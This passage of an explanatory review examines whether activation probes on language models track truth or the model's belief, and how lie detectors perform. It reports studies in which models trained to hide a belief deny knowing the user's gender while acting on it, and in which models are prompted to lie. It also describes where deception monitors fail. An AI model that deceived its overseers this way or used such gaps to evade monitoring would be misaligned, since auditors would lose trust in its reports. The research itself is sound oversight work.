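That test changed how probable an answer was in one prompt, but the facts were familiar, so it is weaker evidence about claims that would be surprising in any context. Comparing rival claims about the same subject in the same wording removes the effect of an unusual name, but not all of the effect of likelihood. If a model believes that Marie Curie discovered krypton, it will usually also assign "krypton" a higher probability than the rival answers.

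To tell whether a probe is tracking the model's belief or an answer's probability, researchers need to make the believed answer less probable without arguing against it. They could give the baking model from Slocum and colleagues' experiments the same kind of prompt, with a rule that rewards wrong answers. The model would then be more likely to write 350 °F, which it believes is wrong. If the probe still scored 350 °F as false, low probability couldn't be the reason.

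A probe might also learn to detect whether a claim is "true and commonly believed", one of the rival properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list. It would then give a low score to a correct claim that most people reject, even if the model accepted it. Labels can make this more likely. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data marks "Humans have five senses" as true, though this is a common belief that is not clearly correct.

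A probe that tracks popular opinion could still pass a coherence check. A better test would use facts that most people get wrong but the model consistently gets right. Low scores on those facts would show that the probe tracks popular opinion instead of the model's beliefs.

### When the probe learns the expected answer

In many of a probe's training examples, the correct answer is also the answer the model should give. Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two such labels "perfect aliasing". In the secret-bit game, some probes trained only on honest conversations with allies ranked the bit backwards with rivals, perhaps because they had learned the answer the task calls for rather than the correct answer. If a model always gives the answer the task calls for, that answer is also the one it is about to give.

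This ambiguity could affect claim checking whenever the model has a reason to reject a claim it believes. For example, a prompt might tell the model to play a sceptic who disputes whatever the user writes. A probe trained only on honest answers might then give correct claims low scores because the model is about to dispute them.

Training on honest conversations alone doesn't always have this effect. Two of the models that Jayabahu trained by reward learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The probes trained on ally conversations still identified the true bit in rival conversations, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

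Small changes to the prompt also affected probe scores. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions on an otherwise unchanged Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs for the true bit in rival conversations ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, fitted on another version, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A large drop in a refitted probe's AUROC can therefore come from the refitting rather than a change in what the model represents.

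Training on both kinds of conversation solved the problem in the main experiments, but it also increased the number of training examples from about 350 to 700. Jayabahu didn't test how much of the improvement came from the extra data. This approach also requires labelled examples in which the correct answer and the expected one differ, and these may not be available for the model being probed.

Formatting can make a truth probe score a correct answer below a wrong one. Von Klinski and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B tasks such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.070, so it almost always ranked the wrong answer higher. Llama 3.3 70B surely knows that 7 + 6 is 13, so the low score doesn't reflect a mistaken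 belief.

The researchers then trained a probe on plain facts together with questions whose instructions demanded the wrong answer. It had an AUROC of 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove this problem. More impressively, it scored 0.976 on true and false answers that followed prompts for characters such as a flat-earther, compared with 0.607 for the plain-statement probe.

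Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a probe is reliable. On Gemma 4 31B, a detector based on asking the model "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on tests for likelihood, instruction-following and the stated belief of a character. But its AUROC was only 0.171 on the answers placed after character prompts. Some other property must have caused the failure, and the researchers don't know which.

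To check whether a probe tracks the expected answer, researchers can keep the claim the same and change what the model has to write, for example by randomly choosing which letter stands for "true". They can also put the claim before any question or instruction and take the hidden state at the end of the claim, which later text can't affect.

### Telltale signs and checks

| Cause of the low score | Telltale sign | Check |
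|---|---|---|
| The model believes the opposite | The claim scores low in every wording, and the model's preferred alternative scores high | Ask the model about the claim in several ways, without using the probe |
| Negation | Scores depend on whether the claim contains "not" | Score the claim and its negation at several layers |
| Several steps | The simple parts get the right scores, but the whole claim scores low | Score the parts separately, and train a probe on claims of similar difficulty |
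| No view | The claim and its rivals all get similar scores | Use a three-way probe, and compare several alternatives |
| Improbable sentence | Scores follow perplexity across claims that the model accepts | Match claims for perplexity, or make the believed answer less probable |
| Unpopular truth | Facts that the model knows but most people reject score low | Test the probe on such facts |
| Expected answer | The score changes with the instructions or answer format | Vary the required answer, and train on cases where it differs from the correct one |

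## What a probe score is worth when checking a claim

A checker could rule out all of these other causes and still learn little from a probe's score. If the score depends on the facts only through the model's stored belief, it is fairly good evidence about whether claims in general are true, but among the claims the model rejects, it is no evidence about which are true. This matters less for jobs that only require knowing what the model believes.

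### Accuracy when the score follows belief

Suppose the model is right about a share *a* of the claims, and the probe reads the model's belief correctly with probability *f*, whether or not the belief is true. In these terms, the earlier formula for a probe that follows beliefs becomes:

accuracy = af + (1 − a)(1 − f).

Suppose the model is right about 90% of claims (a = 0.90) and the probe reads the model's belief correctly 95% of the time (f = 0.95). The probe's accuracy is then 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. On conflict cases, where the model is wrong, the probe can be right only by misreading the belief, so its accuracy is 5%. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims, half of them correct, if the model's errors are split evenly between correct and incorrect claims.

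| Claim | Number | Scored "true" | Scored "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the model holds it true | 4,500 | 4,275 | 225 |
| Incorrect, and the model holds it false | 4,500 | 225 | 4,275 |
| Correct, but the model holds it false | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Incorrect, but the model holds it true | 500 | 475 | 25 |

A probe that matches the model's beliefs more often is less accurate on conflict cases. With f = 0.99, overall accuracy rises to 89.2%, but accuracy on conflict cases falls to 1%. A probe that always matched the model's beliefs would be right on 90% of the claims, as often as the model.

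The result also depends heavily on the subject. If the model is right on half the claims in a field, the probe's accuracy there is 50% for any value of f. If the model is right on 10% of them, a probe with f = 0.95 is right on 14%.

### Claims that the model rejects

A likelihood ratio measures how much a probe score should change a checker's confidence in a claim. It is the probability of that score for a correct claim divided by the probability of the same score for an incorrect one. The checker multiplies the odds that the claim is correct before seeing the score by this ratio to get the odds after seeing it.

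For a claim picked at random from the 10,000, a "true" score is useful evidence that the claim is true. Its likelihood ratio is 0.86/0.14, or about 6, so it turns even odds into about 6 to 1.

Now suppose the checker already knows that the model believes the claim is false. There are 5,000 such claims, and 500 of them (10%) are correct. The probe scores 25 of the 500 correct claims and 225 of the 4,500 incorrect ones as true, which is 5% of each group. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a "true" score leaves the chance that the claim is correct at 10% (25 of 250). A "false" score doesn't change that chance either, since 95% of each group gets one.

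This follows from the assumption and holds at any threshold. If the probe's score depends on the facts only through the model's belief, then among claims the model believes to the same degree, any given score is as likely for a correct claim as for an incorrect one.

A model's beliefs come in degrees. It may firmly reject one claim and only just reject another, and claims of the second kind are probably true more often. A probe that detected the difference would help a checker rank rejected claims. But that information still comes from the model's belief, and the checker could get at least some of it by asking the model how likely each claim is.

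### How much an independent signal would help

The assumption may be too strict, because hidden states could contain some information about the facts that the model's belief doesn't reflect. The next table uses the same hypothetical 5,000 rejected claims and still assumes the probe scores 5% of the incorrect ones as "true", but it assumes a higher rate for the correct ones than before.

| Correct rejected claims scored "true" | Likelihood ratio of a "true" score | Share of "true" scores that are right |
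|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 2 | 18% |
| 25% | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 10 | 53% |

Even with a likelihood ratio of 5, most high-scoring claims are wrong. They are still much better candidates for review than the other rejected claims, of which only about 8% are correct. The starting odds also matter. If only one in 1,000 surprising claims is correct, a ratio of 5 raises a claim's chance of being correct to about 0.5%.

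In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) compared the effects of correctness and the model's own judgement in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers to each of several thousand maths problems and questions about film casts, and kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer. The model then judged one answer of each kind, and Lu kept the pair if both judgements were confident. In one example, a model answered that 14 times 14 is 197, then put the probability that this was correct at 0.86.

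Lu computed a difference-of-means direction from the right and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. The calculation didn't use the model's judgements, and the hidden states came from before the model was asked to judge the answers. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. So training a probe on correct labels didn't stop it from following the model's judgement.

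These judgements are closer to the momentary ones that Yang and Jia describe than to stored beliefs, because the model had given both a right and a wrong answer to every question Lu kept.

Lu's comparison also doesn't measure the likelihood ratio for rejected claims, which requires comparing right and wrong answers that the model rejects alike. The two comparisons can come out very differently. Suppose the hidden state has a correctness component of size 0.5 and, at right angles to it, a judgement component of size 1. A difference-of-means probe trained on answers where the two agree has w equal to twice their sum, which gives these average scores:

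| Answer | Calculation | Average w·h |
|---|---|---|
| Right and endorsed | 2 × (0.25 + 1) | 2.5 |
| Wrong but endorsed | 2 × (−0.25 + 1) | 1.5 |
| Right but rejected | 2 × (0.25 − 1) | −1.5 |
| Wrong and rejected | 2 × (−0.25 − 1) | −2.5 |

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the probe ranks wrong answers the model endorses above right answers it rejects with an AUROC of 0.86, near the top of Lu's range. But among the answers the model rejects, the probe still ranks right ones above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64. With the boundary at 0, it scores about 23% of the right answers in this group and 11% of the wrong ones as true, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.

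Lu's data could show whether real probes have such a signal. For Llama-3.1-8B and the film questions alone, they contain 1,853 right answers and 2,487 wrong ones that the model rejected.

There is already some evidence on the opposite case, where the model gives a wrong answer based on something it has learned. Even a probe that Cheang and colleagues trained on such errors in Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of only 0.69, which suggests a weak independent signal at best.

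### Catching a model that says what it doesn't believe

An auditor may want to know whether a model believes its own statements, for example when it denies having a hidden goal. The auditor then needs a probe that tracks the model's beliefs rather than the facts. A model that states a falsehood it believes isn't lying, so the probe shouldn't flag the statement.

Cooney tested how well current detectors do this on prompted lies from 31 models and on 13 models trained to hide something, since a prompted lie may differ from one learned in training. The trained models covered seven kinds of behaviour and were based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind of model believed the user was female and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

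Such beliefs are hard to check, and Cooney found little evidence that most earlier models of this type held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. Cooney trained new models to believe something about the user's gender. On unfamiliar tasks where gender mattered, the older Qwen version acted on that belief in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%.

The table shows the median results for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

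| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie: a probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions: probabilities of yes-or-no answers, no hidden states | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

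Both activation probes did much worse on the trained models. Part of the problem seems to be the threshold, which Cooney set so that 1% of ordinary replies would count as lies. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.75, meaning they scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time.

The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe was still close to chance, so it probably generalizes poorly to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its drop.

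Another language model that read the reasoning and the answers did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney concludes that detectors could add to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Neither probe in the study is a truth probe trained on plain statements. Von Klinski and colleagues found that truth probes of that kind can behave very differently from the type tested here, so these results don't settle how well a truth probe would do.

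### Reading an answer the model withholds

A related problem is finding out whether a model that answers wrongly knows the right answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police interview method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one.

Dingeto shows the model a multiple-choice question and takes the hidden state at the last token of each option. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, the recognition direction is

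w = average of (state of the correct option − mean state of the other options).

For a new question, the method picks the option whose hidden state lies furthest along w. When eight models were prompted to answer wrongly, the method picked the correct option for 70% to 87% of the questions the models knew and 28% to 40% of those they didn't. Guessing would give 25%.

The likelihood ratios implied by these figures depend heavily on whether the model knows the answer. Assuming four options, with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the method selects the correct option 7 to 20 times as often as any particular wrong one when the model knows the answer, but only 1.2 to 2 times as often when it doesn't. Even the lower range may overstate the signal when the model is firmly mistaken, since the "unknown" questions can include some that the model partly knows.

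Removing knowledge from the model had a similar effect. After Dingeto used an unlearning method on Gemma-2-9b, the share of correct selections on the removed material fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. So the selection method can help distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that doesn't know it, but it can't supply an answer the model never had. It doesn't suit every question or every model, and Dingeto recommends using it alongside other checks.

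Most of these tests use lies that researchers induced. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead applies probes and direct questioning to censored Chinese models, which make false statements that experimenters didn't train them to make. Tests on such models may better predict how a detector would work in practice.

### Slips, clashes and new discoveries

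A slip is a wrong answer that the model could have corrected using its stored knowledge, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. A probe can catch a slip if it tracks that knowledge rather than the answer the model just gave. Yang and Jia's probes mostly failed to catch slips because they tracked the model's commitment to its answer.

Comparing several answers to the same question looks more promising. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states early in a model's reasoning predict a correct answer. These states added little across questions once the prediction accounted for each question's difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used on the Volvo B58 question also ranked the right answers first, although it scored all of them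 below 0.5. A system could therefore sample several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. This can help only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and has some stored knowledge that favours it.

Training a model to act on its own internal signal has the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. The model refused 82% of new questions of the same kind when the training errors were guesses, but only 33% when the errors came from associations it had learned. Errors from learned associations, which most need correcting, may therefore be the hardest to catch.

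A probe score works fairly well for the easier job of flagging claims that conflict with a model's stored knowledge. An editor could run a probe over a long document and check every claim with a low score. Suppose the document contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The probe in the hypothetical example would flag about 17 of the wrong claims and about 137 of the 980 correct ones. The editor would have to check 154 claims instead of 1,000, and about one in nine of those would be wrong.

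That saving is worthwhile as long as the editor treats a flag only as a reason to look up the claim. If the editor deleted every flagged claim, the document would lose far more true claims than false ones. The lost true claims would also be the ones that could have corrected a reader who shared the model's mistakes.

A probe score is least useful for judging a new discovery. Because the discovery wasn't in the model's training text, the model will usually have either an older belief or no belief about it. If it has an older belief, a probe that tracks the model's beliefs will give the discovery the same low score as a mistaken claim that contradicts that belief. The low score may correctly reflect that the claim is surprising, but the person checking it probably knew that already.

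The exception is a discovery that follows from things the model has stored. A model might work out that a new mathematical result is correct when it reads the statement, and a probe could then give the statement a high score. But Poulis and colleagues found, in tests on counting and arithmetic, that probes become less reliable as a claim takes more steps to judge. A proof that someone can check would be much better evidence than a probe score.

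### Testing a probe before relying on it

Anyone who wants to use a probe to verify claims can measure whether it has any independent signal. The test relies on conflict cases.

1. Choose claims in the same format and of the same difficulty as those the probe will have to judge. Leave their subjects out of its training data.
2. Establish what the model believes without using the probe. Ask open questions and have the model judge the claim itself, in several wordings, and keep only claims on which its answers agree.
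3. Build the conflict set from both knowledge edits and dated facts. Edits can supply as many cases as necessary, while facts that changed after the model's training, such as a company's chief executive, supply errors that nobody implanted.
4. Set the threshold on separate data. Then report how many claims the probe scores as true in each of the four combinations of belief and fact.
5. Ask the model directly whether each claim is true, and report the same four figures for its plain answers.
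6. Have a person or program check the same claims against outside evidence, and report those four figures too.

The edited part of the conflict set should include true claims implanted the same way as the false ones, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing edited material. The results for edits and dated facts should also stay separate, because an implanted error may leave traces that an ordinary one doesn't.

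For claims the model rejects, the likelihood ratio is the share of correct claims that the probe scores "true" divided by the share of incorrect claims that it scores "true". Distinguishing a share of 10% from one of 5% takes about 430 correct and 430 incorrect claims, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In one of Lu's control tests, two models had rejected only 13 and 4 correct answers, and the results for both were inconclusive.

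The most important baseline is the model's plain answers. If the model has no reason to lie, a probe that only tracks the model's beliefs should give roughly the same four figures as its answers, so there would be little reason to use the probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that common probing methods even performed worse than prompting the model in some settings. For claims the model has generated itself, the comparison should also include simple signals such as the length of the answer, the probability the model gave it and the difficulty of the question.

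The check against outside evidence shows how much the probe misses. For a change of chief executive, the evidence might be a company announcement published after the model was trained. The quality of the evidence matters as much as the quality of the checker, because a detector like RAGognizer, which compares an answer with supplied text, will accept a falsehood that the text supports. But when the model's belief conflicts with the facts, outside evidence has an advantage that tuning can't give the probe, because it can contain the fact the model lacks.

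### Combining probes from several models

If one model has a fact wrong, another may have it right, so one could run probes on several models and take a majority vote. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

Take three models with the same hypothetical values as before, so that each probe is right on 86% of the claims. If all their errors are independent, the majority is right on 94.7%. If the models share the same beliefs and only the probes' reading errors are independent, the majority reads the shared belief correctly 99.3% of the time, and its accuracy is

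0.90 × 0.993 + 0.10 × 0.007 ≈ 89.4%.

On claims that all three models get wrong, the majority vote is right only 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single probe, because voting removes the occasional misreadings that would have given the right answer.

Combining several detectors on the same model has the same weakness. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) found that an ensemble of internal-state detectors outperformed single detectors in vision-language models. An ensemble can read a model's internal states more accurately, including any that reflect a false belief.

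Different models do make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If M forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

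(1 + (M − 1)r)/M.

Averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 cuts the variance by only about 15% compared with a single forecast, whereas independent errors would cut it by 67%. Adding more models with the same correlation couldn't bring the total reduction above 23%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. On two of the four datasets, combining the models didn't reduce their bias.

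Newer and better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Shared training data is a likely reason. If several models learned from the same web pages, a misconception on those pages could enter all of them. But the correlations don't prove this, because some questions may lead models to the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists similar text, features of the questions and errors in the answer key as possible causes, and rules out only answer-key errors as the main cause. For verification, the overlap in the models' errors matters more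 than its cause.

These studies compare the models' outputs, but the overlap also appears in their hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. In most comparisons, a probe on another model's hidden states did about as well as one on the model's own. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so signs that one would fail usually applied to the other as well.

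On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, but it had none on maths problems. So different models' hidden states contain some separate information about facts, and pooling probes could help where the models' knowledge differs.

A checker can estimate how much to expect from pooling before training any probes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples several answers from each of two models and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. It then computes

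shared-error rate = (pairs with the same wrong answer) / (pairs with at least one wrong answer).

Suppose two models each answer a question five times, and each gives the same wrong answer four times and the right answer once. Pairing each answer from one model with each answer from the other gives 25 pairs. One pair has two right answers. Of the other 24, 16 have the same wrong answer twice, so the rate is 16/24, or 0.67. A second model with such a high rate across the relevant questions would add little to the check.

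If the models disagree about a claim, that can be a useful reason to look for outside evidence. But if a discovery was made after all of them were trained, they may all still reflect the older view. Their probes would then all give the discovery a low score, and that agreement would be no more evidence against it than a single low score.
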